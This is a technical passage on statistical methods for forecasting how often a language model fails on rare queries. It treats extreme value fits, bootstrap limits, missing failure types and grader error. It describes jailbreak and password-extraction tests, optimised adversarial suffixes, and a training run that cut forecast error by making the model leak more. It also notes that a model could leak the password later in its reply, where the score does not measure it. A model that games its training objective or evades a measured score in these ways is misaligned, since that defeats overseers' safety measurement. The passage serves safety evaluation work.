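Ten tail observations are too few for the normal approximation. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest having at least 30 before using it for a sample quantile far out in the tail. In their simulation of 200 draws from a very heavy-tailed distribution, an approximation based on extreme value theory closely matched the true distribution of the 5th and 40th most extreme values, but the normal approximation did comparably well only at the 60th.

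A **profile likelihood** interval contains every value of σ that fits the data well enough compared with the best estimate. For a 95% interval, the log-likelihood must be within 1.92 of its maximum. In the example this gives 0.114 to 0.399 for σ and 0.8% to 51% for Q(100,000), close to the exact answer. The cut-off of 1.92 is a large-sample approximation, but the interval doesn't have to be symmetric, and it is the same whether the developer works with scores or probabilities. When the tail shape is also unknown, the developer finds the best-fitting shape and scale for each candidate value of Q(N), a step called profiling.

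A **Bayesian posterior** combines the same likelihood with a prior for σ. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, which makes every order of magnitude equally plausible, the 95% credible interval for Q(100,000) is the same as the chi-square interval, 0.9% to 55%. Drawing σ from this posterior and then a maximum for each σ gives the same prediction interval as before, 0.9% to 68%.

A more informative prior could use tail scales from earlier models. If that prior were equivalent to ten additional excesses averaging 0.2, the interval for Q(100,000) would narrow to between 1.5% and 33%. This is an improvement if the new model's tail resembles the earlier ones, but if training has changed the tail, the interval narrows just as much around a misleading value.

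All the intervals in the next table assume independent queries, an exponential tail and an exact threshold rank.

| Method | Interval for Q(100,000) | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.9% to 55% | None |
| Delta method, on the score | 0.2% to 32% | The estimated score is normal |
| Delta method, on log σ | 0.6% to 44% | The log of the estimate is normal |
| Profile likelihood | 0.8% to 51% | The large-sample cut-off holds |
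| Bayesian, prior 1/σ | 0.9% to 55% | The prior is reasonable |

### Resampling the evaluation

The bootstrap avoids these formulas and works for averages and many other statistics, but it fails for the largest values in a sample. To use it here, a developer would draw 1,000 scores with replacement from the 1,000 measured ones, refit the line, repeat this many times and take the spread of the forecasts as the uncertainty.

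The resampled maximum equals the original maximum whenever the resample includes the top score. For n scores, this happens with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^n, which again approaches 63% as n grows. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this to prove that the bootstrap is inconsistent (it stays wrong however large the sample) for the maximum of a uniform distribution. In the limit, the true sampling error has a smooth exponential distribution, but the bootstrap assigns at least 63% probability to an error of exactly zero.

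A resample cannot contain a score above the highest one measured, so resampling cannot reproduce a new evaluation that includes a worse query. The Gumbel-tail method has the same problem, because it uses ten scores regardless of the evaluation's size. Chernozhukov and colleagues state the general result that the ordinary bootstrap is not consistent for extreme quantiles.

One remedy is to draw fewer scores than the evaluation contains. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Swanepoel gave conditions in 1986 under which this "m out of n" bootstrap consistently estimates the distribution of a sample maximum. The resample has to grow with the sample, but slowly enough that its share of the sample shrinks toward zero. A resample of 100 from 1,000 scores contains the top score only about 10% of the time, so its maximum varies much more realistically than that of a full-size resample.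 But the ten highest of 100 scores describe the top 10% of queries instead of the top 1%, so the developer has to rescale the results to the full evaluation size. *moonboot* (2024), an R package, implements several versions of the method and uses the maximum of a uniform sample as a test case.

Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a version for extreme quantiles called extremal subsampling. It draws smaller samples without replacement. They suggest a subsample size of 50 plus the square root of the full sample's size, or 81 for 1,000 queries. The method measures each subsample's error against a less extreme quantile of the full sample, which can be estimated more reliably, and divides by a gap between quantiles so the scale cancels. It needs no estimate of the tail shape and can handle some dependence between observations.

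Another approach is to split the data into blocks, keep the highest value from each (the block maxima method), and resample those maxima. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2024) shows that ordinary resampling is consistent when the blocks don't overlap, but fails when they do, even if the data are independent. Splitting 1,000 queries into non-overlapping blocks of 100 gives only ten maxima, though, so resampling them does not avoid the problem of a small sample.

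A **parametric bootstrap** simulates new scores from the fitted tail, so its samples can contain values above the observed maximum. In the example, the developer would repeatedly draw ten excesses from an exponential distribution with mean 0.2 and re-estimate σ each time. The middle 95% of the simulated forecasts runs from 0.4% to 37%, which is too low at both ends. If the developer instead divides each simulated estimate by 0.2 and uses these ratios to solve for the true σ, as in the chi-square calculation, the result is the same interval as before, from 0.9% to 55%.

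The extremal bootstrap of Chernozhukov and colleagues is a parametric method that also uses an estimated tail shape. They say it is more accurate than subsampling when its stronger assumptions hold, and that it can estimate the error of forecasts that extend beyond the data. Forecasts of rare failures often do, because 1,000 queries contain on average only 0.01 examples from the top 1 in 100,000.

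### An interval for the regression forecast itself

The intervals so far are based on the average excess. The Gumbel-tail method uses a regression, which has a different error distribution, so centring a chi-square interval on its forecast would be a mistake. There appear to be no published intervals for Gumbel-tail forecasts, though the search was limited.

The closest work is in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which forecasts the probability that the worst of n unseen queries exceeds a threshold t. The forecast is 1 − F(t)^n, where F(t) is the fraction of evaluation queries at or below t. This accounts for random variation in the maximum but treats the estimated fraction as exact. It also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation.

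The test of that forecast used 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful queries, split at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The forecasts matched the deployment results well. But the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and rewrites of the same query would usually have appeared in both, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for a much larger deployment with new kinds of query.

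Schwarzer and Niekum provide most of what an interval for the regression forecast would need. They derive a limiting law for the forecast's error, which is the distribution that the error approaches as the evaluation grows while k, the number of scores in the fit, stays fixed. In a large evaluation with an exponential tail, the j-th highest score behaves like Q_ψ(m) − σ log Γ_j, where Γ_j is the sum of j independent exponential variables with mean 1. The regression places that score at Q_ψ(m) − σ log j. The highest deployment score behaves like Q_ψ(m) + σ(log(N/m) + G). Subtracting it from the forecast and dividing by σ removes both Q_ψ(m) and σ, so the resulting law depends only on k and N/m.

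For ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation, this law gives the average overestimate of 2.10σ described above, or 1.53σ measured against the realised maximum. Schwarzer and Niekum checked these averages by simulation. At each of five values of N/m, they ran the regression a million times on simulated exponential scores, with 10,000 scores per evaluation. The simulated averages agreed with the theory to within about 0.005σ.

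The averages in their table rise by 0.73σ for each tenfold increase in N/m. Since log(10) is 2.30, this implies that the regression overestimates the tail scale by about 32% on average. Subtracting 2.10 times the fitted tail scale would therefore usually overcorrect, and no fixed correction would remove the random part of the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum use the law to explain bias. A prediction interval is an inference from their result, and a developer could simulate one as follows:

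1. Draw ten independent exponential variables with mean 1, add them up to get Γ₁ to Γ₁₀, and use −log Γ_j as the ten highest scores.
2. Fit the Gumbel-tail regression to these scores, with log(1/j) as the log survival of the j-th highest. Record the forecast at log(N/m), which is 4.61 for a hundredfold extrapolation, and the fitted tail scale.
3. Draw a Gumbel variable G and take log(N/m) + G as the highest deployment score.
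4. Subtract the forecast from that score and divide by the fitted tail scale.
5. Repeat many times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

The developer would then multiply both percentiles by the tail scale fitted to the real evaluation and add each product to the real forecast. Step 4 has to divide by the fitted tail scale because the developer doesn't know the true one. The simulated ratios then include the error in estimating the scale, as the chi-square calculation does. Leaving out G in step 3 gives a confidence interval for Q(N) instead of a prediction interval for the worst query.

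The percentiles would both correct the average upward bias and give the interval the right width. They would be the same for every model and behaviour with the same k and N/m, so a developer would need to simulate them only once for each pair of values. For an exactly exponential tail and a large evaluation, the interval's coverage should be close to 95%. For other smooth tails of the Gumbel type, Schwarzer and Niekum's law holds only in the limit, and an evaluation of 1,000 queries may be far from that limit.

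## Tail shape and failure types missing from the evaluation

The intervals so far assume an exponential tail. That assumption can fail because the tail of the sampled queries bends, or because deployment contains a kind of query missing from the evaluation. A developer can allow for a bend by making the interval much wider. A missing kind of query does not affect the scores, so no calculation on those scores can allow for it.

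### A tail with an unknown shape

The **generalised Pareto distribution** adds a tail shape ξ to the exponential model. The fraction of excesses larger than y becomes (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which approaches e^(−y/σ) as ξ approaches zero. If k of the m evaluation scores exceed the threshold u, the tail quantile is

Q_ψ(N) = u + (σ/ξ)[(kN/m)^ξ − 1].

Each tenfold increase in N raises the score by more than the last one did if ξ is positive, and by less if ξ is negative. A negative ξ also limits the scores to at most u − σ/ξ. The definition of the elicitation score sets no upper limit, but a population of queries can still have one, for instance if no query makes the model fail more than 2% of the time.

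In the running example, the exponential forecast for 100,000 queries was 7%. If σ stays at 0.2, changing ξ to −0.2 lowers the forecast to 0.7%, and changing it to +0.2 raises it to 58%. Holding σ fixed exaggerates the contrast a little. The average excess in this model is σ/(1 − ξ), so a developer who changed ξ would also have to change σ to match the observed average.

| Tail shape ξ | Q(100,000), σ held at 0.2 | Q(100,000), average excess held at 0.2 | Frequency of queries above 50%, average excess held at 0.2 |
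|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.7% | 1.3% | None |
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 1 in 84 million |
| +0.2 | 58% | 38% | 1 in 167,000 |

Ten exceedances are too few to narrow ξ to the range in the table. The large-sample standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate is (1 + ξ)/√k, or about 0.32 for ten exceedances from an exponential tail. A rough 95% interval centred on zero would therefore run from −0.62 to +0.62, three times as wide as that range.

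Estimating the shape as well as the scale raises the delta-method standard error of the forecast score from 0.44 to 1.16. The 95% interval for Q(100,000) then runs from about one in 150 billion to 76%. The lower end is impossible, since ten of the 1,000 evaluation queries already had far higher probabilities. A profile likelihood interval avoids this problem because the fitted tail must extend at least to the highest observed score. But its upper end would be above 99% if the ten excesses had the spacing that an exponential tail typically produces.

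### Why the scores can't settle the shape

The three tails in the table are almost identical over the range the evaluation covers. With the average excess held at 0.2, their scores for the top 1 in 1,000 queries differ by less than 0.03, while the highest score in an evaluation varies by about 0.25 from one sample to the next. For the top 1 in 100,000, the three tails' scores differ by about 1.5.

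For the same reason, the goodness-of-fit tests that Jones and colleagues suggest would give little protection. Suppose a developer tests the exponential tail at the 5% level when ξ is really 0.2. By the large-sample approximation, a test on ten exceedances would reject the exponential about 10% of the time, compared with 5% if the exponential were correct, so a failure to reject is almost no evidence about whether ξ is 0 or 0.2. Detecting this shape 80% of the time takes about 200 exceedances, or 20,000 queries at the same threshold. Even a powerful test would check only the part of the tail that contains data.

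Lowering the threshold gives more exceedances from the same evaluation. Extreme value estimators use only k of a sample's n observations, with k much smaller than n, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes error guarantees that depend on k instead of n. If the developer in the example used the top 10% of scores instead of the top 1%, the standard error of ξ would fall from 0.32 to 0.1. The standard error of the forecast would fall by only about 40%, because the extrapolation would start further from its target. The developer would also have to assume that one generalised Pareto distribution fits all scores from the top 1 in 10 to the top 1 in 100,000.

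A common way to choose a threshold is to refit the tail at several thresholds and look for a range where ξ is stable. With 1,000 queries, this stability is weak evidence because the fits share most of their data and tend to agree even when they are all wrong. If the developer picks the threshold after seeing the forecasts, the interval also leaves out the error from that choice.

A developer can average over several tail shapes instead of choosing one, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. This avoids treating ξ as known, but the result then depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the three shapes in the table get equal prior weight and the data look exactly exponential. The two curved tails each fit about 82% as well as the straight one, so the weights change only slightly, from a third each to 31%, 38% and 31%. The average frequency of queries above 50%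 is then about one in 540,000, roughly 160 times the exponential forecast, and nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail. If the prior gave that tail a weight of only 1% and split the rest evenly, the average would be about one in 17 million. Choosing between these priors would require evidence beyond the ten scores, such as results from past models.

### The curvature term

Schwarzer and Niekum derive how curvature in the tail affects the Gumbel-tail method's straight-line forecast. A score has depth y if one query in e^y reaches it, and q(y) is the score at depth y. If the tail is exponential, q is a straight line whose slope is the tail scale. Their formula for the forecast minus the highest deployment score starts with a rank term, which is the sampling noise and bias discussed in the previous section, followed by a **curvature term** proportional to −q″ at the depth where the evaluation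 ends.

Because of the minus sign, the forecast is too high when the tail is lighter than exponential (q bends downwards, so q″ is negative) and too low when the tail is heavier (q bends upwards). For a generalised Pareto tail, q″ = ξq′, so the curvature term always has the opposite sign to ξ.

The remainder in Schwarzer and Niekum's formula becomes negligible in large evaluations only if q″/q′ approaches zero deep in the tail. That holds for many smooth distributions of the Gumbel type but not for generalised Pareto tails with a fixed non-zero ξ, where the remainder stays comparable to the sampling noise at every evaluation size.

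The ratio q″/q′ can shrink toward zero slowly. For the normal distribution, which has a Gumbel-type tail that is not straight, the ratio is about −0.08 at the top 1 in 1,000 and still about −0.05 at the top 1 in 100,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum expect the error on curved tails to fall and then rise as k increases, because fitting more scores reduces noise but adds curvature.

### Five scores on WildChat conversations

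In the first version of their paper, Schwarzer and Niekum measured these errors on conversations from WildChat. They scored each conversation in several ways, some using Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. They repeatedly drew 5,000 conversations, fitted the line to the ten highest scores and forecast the highest score among 50,000 others. The table gives the average error in units of the tail's local scale, with positive values for forecasts that were too high. The last column subtracts the average of the rank term, 0.79, which is the same for every score.

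| Score | Average error | Without the rank term |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rating from the Detoxify classifier | +2.46 | +1.67 |
| Length of the assistant's turn | +1.85 | +1.06 |
| Average negative log-likelihood per token | +0.83 | +0.04 |
| Log probability of an offensive first word | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Total negative log-likelihood | −0.66 | −1.45 |

For four of the five scores, the forecast was too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum treat total negative log-likelihood as an outlier because it adds up correlated values over a whole response and its individual forecasts varied enormously. For average negative log-likelihood per token, sampling bias alone almost exactly accounts for the error.

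Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the large positive errors to scores with an upper limit, such as the length of an assistant's turn. The ten highest of 5,000 scores cover depths from about 6.2 to 8.5, while the highest of 50,000 lies at about 10.8. If the tail flattens between those depths, a line fitted to the ten scores misses the change. They ran the same analysis on a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, and again found a large positive error that the rank and curvature terms did not explain. Enlarging the evaluation from 1,000 to 25,000, with a deployment always ten times larger, did not bring the average error for length or toxicity down to the rank term. This is consistent with an upper limit, because the tail would still flatten beyond the depths that the larger evaluation covers.

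This kind of error is cautious in a safety forecast, but a developer cannot count on it. Of the five scores, the offensive-word score is the closest to an elicitation score, and its tail pushed the forecast down, although the upward bias of the rank term hid this effect. Schwarzer and Niekum later found that forecasts of almost the same quantity were too low for all eleven models they tested on toxic prompts.

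The averages also depend on how the conversations are sampled. Schwarzer and Niekum write that sampling without replacement changed them by at most about 25%, but the numbers they report show larger changes. The average fell from 1.85 to 0.96 for length and from 0.35 to 0.06 for offensive words, and it rose from 0.83 to 1.13 for the average negative log-likelihood, though all four averages stayed positive.

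Correcting for curvature would require a reliable estimate of q″, which Schwarzer and Niekum could not get even from hundreds of thousands of conversations. For response length, their estimate of the curvature term went from −4.71 to +2.48 when they fitted the tail over a wide window instead of a narrow one, though the total error hardly changed. A developer with 1,000 queries has far less data for the same estimate.

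No single value of k suited every score. As k rose from 10 to 500, the average error for response length fell through zero to −1.51, roughly as it would for an exponential tail. The average error for the average negative log-likelihood rose from +1.13 to +6.65 over the same range.

### A failure type that never entered the sample

So far, the highest deployment scores have belonged to the same tail as the evaluation scores. Now suppose that a fraction ε of queries belongs to a separate type with much higher scores, such as prompts that contain a particular trigger. The probability that m evaluation queries include none of this type while N deployment queries include at least one is

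(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a failure type makes up one query in 20,000, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of missing it, and a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 99.3% chance of including it. The chance that both happen is about 94%. Reducing that to 5% would take an evaluation of about 60,000 queries. With the original sample sizes, any failure type with a frequency between about one in 1,500 and one in 140,000 is more likely than not to be missing from the evaluation and appear in deployment.

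Schwarzer and Niekum add an **occupancy term** to their formula for this case. It is the gap between the highest score of the rare type and the score that the common tail would have produced, and it always makes the forecast too low. In a test described below, which included a few prompts optimised to make a model leak a password, the typical forecast error for one password was 5.3 orders of magnitude.

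A wider interval does not solve this problem. One model could have the exponential tail of the running example, and another could differ only in that one query in 20,000 always makes it fail. The true Q(100,000) is 7% for the first model and 100% for the second. In 95% of evaluations, the query type that always causes failure is absent, and the scores then follow the same distribution for both models, so no statistical test on those scores can distinguish the models.

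A 95% interval that is valid for both models must reach 100% in at least 95% of evaluations of the model with the hidden failure. Fewer than 5% of those evaluations contain the failing type, so nearly all the intervals that reach 100% must come from evaluations without it. The same procedure would therefore give an upper end of 100% in at least 94.7% of evaluations of the exponential model, which has no hidden failure. A developer who reports a narrower interval is assuming, explicitly or not, that the failing type does not exist.

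A generalised Pareto fit does not correct for a failure type missing from the evaluation, because its flexible shape can only follow the observed scores, which the missing type does not affect. Averaging over shapes may happen to produce an interval wide enough to cover the true failure rate, including the missing type, but the interval would be just as wide if that type did not exist.

Information from outside the sample can help. If a developer knew that every dangerous type made up at least one query in 300, an evaluation of 1,000 queries would have at least a 96% chance of including any given type. A developer who can list the likely types can sample each one separately, but this doesn't help with types missing from the list. Splitting a rare failure into milder steps, as Eshra and colleagues do, can reach failures that ordinary sampling would miss, but probably only if the scores rise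 gradually on the way to them, which might not happen with an isolated trigger.

Developers can also search for failures directly, by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by searching over the wrong kind of attack or getting stuck before reaching the worst case. A successful search proves that a failure type exists but does not estimate ε.

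### Changed queries and adaptive attackers

An evaluation can miss a hidden failure type even when its queries come from the same population as deployment queries, but a large enough evaluation will eventually include it. Under **distribution shift**, the two populations differ, and a larger evaluation only gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population. Jones and colleagues assume that the populations match. They suggest using past queries or a small beta test to make this roughly true, but note that a beta test cannot account for changes over time. The calculator-hacking estimate described earlier was about twenty times too low, which shows how much a mismatch can matter even without extrapolation.

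Checking that test queries resemble real ones gives limited reassurance about rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have arbitrarily different tail quantiles at a large enough deployment size. For example, if one query in a million changes from being harmless to always causing a failure, the overall distribution barely changes, but the worst query likely to appear in a deployment of ten million does.

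In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. A sampling interval computed from the mild prompts would not have accounted for this increase, because those prompts contain no information about how severe the other families are.

The forecasts also treat deployment as N independent draws, but an adaptive attacker's queries are not independent. In Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, the attackers did not react to the model's answers. A real attacker can read a refusal, adjust the prompt and try again, so a hundred attempts may reach a score that random queries would reach only after millions. An attacker with access to the model's weights can go further. Schwarzer and Niekum generated some of their prompts with 80 steps each of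 Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which swaps tokens in a suffix to make a chosen output more likely. Q(N) does not describe such a search for any value of N, because the result depends on the attacker's method and effort.

Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecasts during deployment as new queries arrive. This would reduce the mismatch with current traffic, but the queries could still change after the latest forecast.

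### Training a model to be forecastable

Better statistics cannot recover a failure type that is missing from the evaluation, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. Their **forecastability training** fine-tunes a model so that the Gumbel-tail method predicts its worst scores more accurately. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and use the squared error between the forecast and actual scores as the training loss.

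Training could reduce this loss by making the model more dangerous, for example by raising its evaluation scores until the line reached the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this in a run with a single fixed split and no safeguard. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore lets a score influence training only when the update would lower that score. Increases are then less likely but still possible, because all the scores depend on the same weights.

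Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. The system prompt gives the model a password and forbids revealing it, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The elicitation probability is the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. They trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others. Most prompts come from four families of moderately effective jailbreaks, and 0.32% have an optimised suffix. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of the optimised ones about 87% of the time, and they are then all among the 891 deployment prompts.

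Their baseline was post-hoc calibration, which corrects the forecast without changing the model. They fitted a correction of the form α × forecast + β to the 33 training passwords and applied it to the seven held-out ones. This can remove a consistent bias, such as the average of the rank term, but it cannot correct for a missing type, because two passwords with the same common scores get the same corrected forecast even if one's rare prompts are much more dangerous than the other's.

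| Method, password game at 0.6 billion parameters | Reduction in squared forecast error |
|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Less than 6-fold |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning, with or without calibration | Less than 6-fold |
| Forecastability training | About 60-fold |
| Forecastability training with calibration | About 75-fold |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error is about one-eighth as large. Both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

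The first run at 8 billion parameters reduced the squared error only 1.44-fold. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the original model leaked the password almost every time on many prompts, which left little forecast error to remove, and that training was too short. After they strengthened the system prompt and generated new adversarial prompts, the reduction was at least 131-fold at all four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The first result is therefore poor evidence that the method fails on larger models, but it shows that the gain depends strongly on the test.

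In their other main test, they trained a small neural network to cross an 8 × 8 grid while avoiding traps. They scored the agent by its expected regret, which is how far its return fell short of the best possible on average. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. An evaluation of 96 layouts usually contained none with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three on average. Forecastability training reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from training the agent to earn higher returns. Calibration alone reduced it 6-fold. Adding calibration increased the reduction to 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for training on returns, so the errors left by forecastability training were easier to remove with this simple correction.

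### Whether forecastability is evidence of safety

Some of the improvement comes from squeezing the highest scores together rather than from straightening the tail, because forecast errors scale with the spread of those scores. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much of the gain would remain without this compression. In a harder version of the password game, their main method reduced the squared error 185-fold, but after they adjusted for spread, the error was about five times larger than the original model's. They offer the adjustment as a diagnostic, since other reasonable adjustments would give different values. Compressing the tail does make real forecasts more accurate, but the training achieved this by changing the model a great deal.

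A version of the training designed for developers who want to keep the model close to the original limits both compression and movement away from the original scores. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts. Most of the gain remained after the adjustment for spread, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. These smaller gains are better evidence that training can change a tail's shape, especially since the WildChat prompts came from real users.

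Training against a score can also make it a worse measure of danger. In the password game, a model could learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score does not measure it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. Neither the forecastability-trained model nor the model with ordinary safety fine-tuning leaked it in any reply. Forecastability training also improved five forecasting methods that it had not used, including a generalised Pareto fit, by factors of 153 to 632, so the gain was not specific to one forecasting method.

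The main weakness is that Schwarzer and Niekum built the rare failures themselves and included them in training. They trained on 33 passwords with about 100 optimised prompts in total, and tested the held-out passwords with the same five families of attack. The results show that a model can learn to handle a rare failure type well enough that a small evaluation without that type still gives a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that they tested only the kinds of input they had trained on, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for a type absent from training. They also optimised the suffixes against the original model, so low leak probabilities on those prompts don't show what an attacker could achieve by optimising against the trained model.

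Training could make the forecast worse for an unanticipated failure type. If training lowers the common scores but leaves those of the unanticipated type unchanged, the forecast will fall even though the worst deployment query is just as dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum describe this effect for training on benign inputs alone, and it could occur in forecastability training whenever the training data lack a failure type.

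The method also needs scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training, and a developer who has those scores has already had a chance to find the rare failures directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations, such as for new sets of tasks after release. There, a forecast for a trained model could be better evidence than one for an untrained model if the new tasks contain the same kinds of failure. A stronger test would withhold an entire family of attacks from training and check whether the forecast stayed accurate when that family appeared in deployment.

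## Error in the measured probabilities

The intervals so far treat the elicitation score of every evaluation query as known. A developer often estimates this score by sampling a limited number of answers and using a grader (a person, a program or another model) to decide which are harmful. Both steps introduce errors. A tail forecast uses only the highest scores, which tend to be those that the errors raised.

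### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a fixed text gives the exact probability of that text. This method, which Jones and colleagues used in most of their misuse tests, has no sampling error. If the text is harmful, though, its probability is only a lower bound on the elicitation probability, which may be far higher. The keyword probabilities that Jones and colleagues report apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

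Repeated sampling measures the real harm more closely because it counts harmful answers in any wording. The developer draws k answers to a query, grades them, and uses the harmful fraction as the estimate. This takes more compute, and the result is noisier.

Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same chemical and biological topics. They kept only cases where every query in a first batch of 100 had an estimated elicitation probability below 0.5. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers to each if fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The table compares the Gumbel-tail forecast of the worst-query risk with a forecast that uses the highest probability in the evaluation set.

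| Cases | Error measure | Gumbel-tail | Evaluation maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Absolute | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| All | Base-10 log | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Maximum rises above 0.5 only in deployment | Absolute | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Maximum rises above 0.5 only in deployment | Base-10 log | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The main text gives the first absolute error as 0.172, while the appendix gives 0.12. A log error of 0.17 is a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 50 for the fixed outputs. As with the misaligned actions, most of this difference probably comes from larger probabilities. An absolute error of 0.12 combined with a factor of 1.5 suggests worst-query risks of tens of percent. The deployments were also smaller, with at most 10,000 queries.

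The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the maximum exceeded 0.5 only in deployment. That figure leaves out false alarms, where the forecast exceeded 0.5 but the deployment maximum did not. For behaviour frequency, the average log error was 0.76 for single forecasts and 0.52 for averaged ones.

### Zeros and lucky hits

If 100 answers to a query include no harmful ones, the estimated probability is zero and the score −log(−log 0) is minus infinity, a point no line can pass through. By the binomial bound, zero harmful answers in 100 are compatible with a probability of up to about 3%, which has a score of −1.25. Jones and colleagues could not use their log-normal baseline in this experiment because too many queries had probabilities too small to measure.

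In the running example, the ten highest elicitation probabilities range from 0.0025% to 0.12%. With 100 answers per query, there is a 79% chance that none of the ten queries would produce a hit. Getting about ten hits from each would take roughly 1.6 million answers in total, even if the developer knew which ten queries to sample.

The opposite problem arises when some queries get hits by luck. Suppose that all 1,000 evaluation queries have a true elicitation probability of exactly 0.5%, and the developer draws 100 answers for each. About 606 queries will have no hits, 304 will have one, 76 will have two and 14 will have three or more. The ten highest estimates will therefore be 3% or 4%, six to eight times the true value. This error is called **selection bias**, and it occurs because the developer picks the queries with the highest estimates, which are usually the ones that got the most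 hits by luck.

The tail fit then treats this luck as real variation between queries. If two of the top ten estimates are 4% and the other eight are 3%, the Gumbel-tail method forecasts 9% for Q(100,000), but the true value is 0.5%.

Checking the forecast against deployment queries measured in the same way would not reveal the mistake. With 10,000 such queries, the highest estimate would usually be about 5%, while the same line forecasts 6%. The forecast would look accurate, although both numbers are at least ten times too high. Jones and colleagues' repeated-sampling test also compares one set of estimates with another. The problem is probably small for their higher probabilities, since 100 answers give a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a probability of 30%. It could matter more for substances where harmful answers were rare.

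### Sampling again, or modelling the noise

**Two-stage resampling** removes most of the selection bias. The developer uses a first round of answers only to choose candidates, then scores those candidates using only new answers. In the example, about 90 queries would have at least two hits in the first round. With 2,000 new answers each, their estimates would cluster around 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The highest of the 90 would still be about 0.9%, because choosing the maximum of the new estimates brings back some selection bias. This is far better than 4%, but the second round adds 180,000 answers to the original 100,000.

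The first round can also discard queries that belong in the tail. A query with a true probability of 3% has a 19% chance of getting fewer than two hits in 100 answers. Discarding such queries makes the forecast too low, so the cut-off for the second round should be lenient.

Jones and colleagues suggest a similar way to reduce sampling, in which the developer stops sampling from queries that are unlikely to be among those with the highest probabilities. But if the developer keeps the early answers in the final estimate, it will still include the early hits that occurred by chance.

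A **hierarchical model** accounts for the noise without requiring more answers. Its first level is a distribution of true elicitation probabilities across queries, and its second is a binomial distribution of hits for each query given its true probability. Fitting both levels to all the counts shows how much of the variation between queries is not due to chance. In the example, the counts vary almost exactly as much as they would if every query had the same probability, so the model would pull all the estimates towards 0.5%.

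Suppose instead that the fitted distribution of true probabilities is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.22%. For a query with three hits in 100, the model's estimate is 0.73% rather than 3%. A query with no hits gets a range of plausible probabilities, which avoids the infinite score.

The developer should fit the tail to random draws from these ranges instead of to each query's best estimate, because the best estimates vary less than the true probabilities and would make the tail too short. A hierarchical model's estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of failure probabilities across queries. If a query fails 3% of the time but the assumed distribution makes this almost impossible, the model will estimate a much lower probability, as if the observed failures were mostly luck. Drawing new answers for the highest-scoring queries is a good way to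 check for this error.

### Errors by the grader

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In a million answers, the grader will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most about ten harmful ones, so the measured rate will be about 100 times the true rate. Drawing more answers reduces the random error in the measured rate but not the error caused by the grader.

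If s is the fraction of harmful answers that the grader catches and f is the fraction of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. The correction requires a very precise estimate of f. Suppose people label 100,000 answers as harmless, and the grader flags 100 of them. The estimate of f is 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. That standard error is ten times the true rate of harmful answers. Combining it with the sampling error in the flagged rate gives a 95% interval for the harmful rate from zero (after cutting off negative values) to about 1 in 4,600. About 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of f. Reducing the upper end to twice the true rate would take tens of millions of labelled harmless answers.

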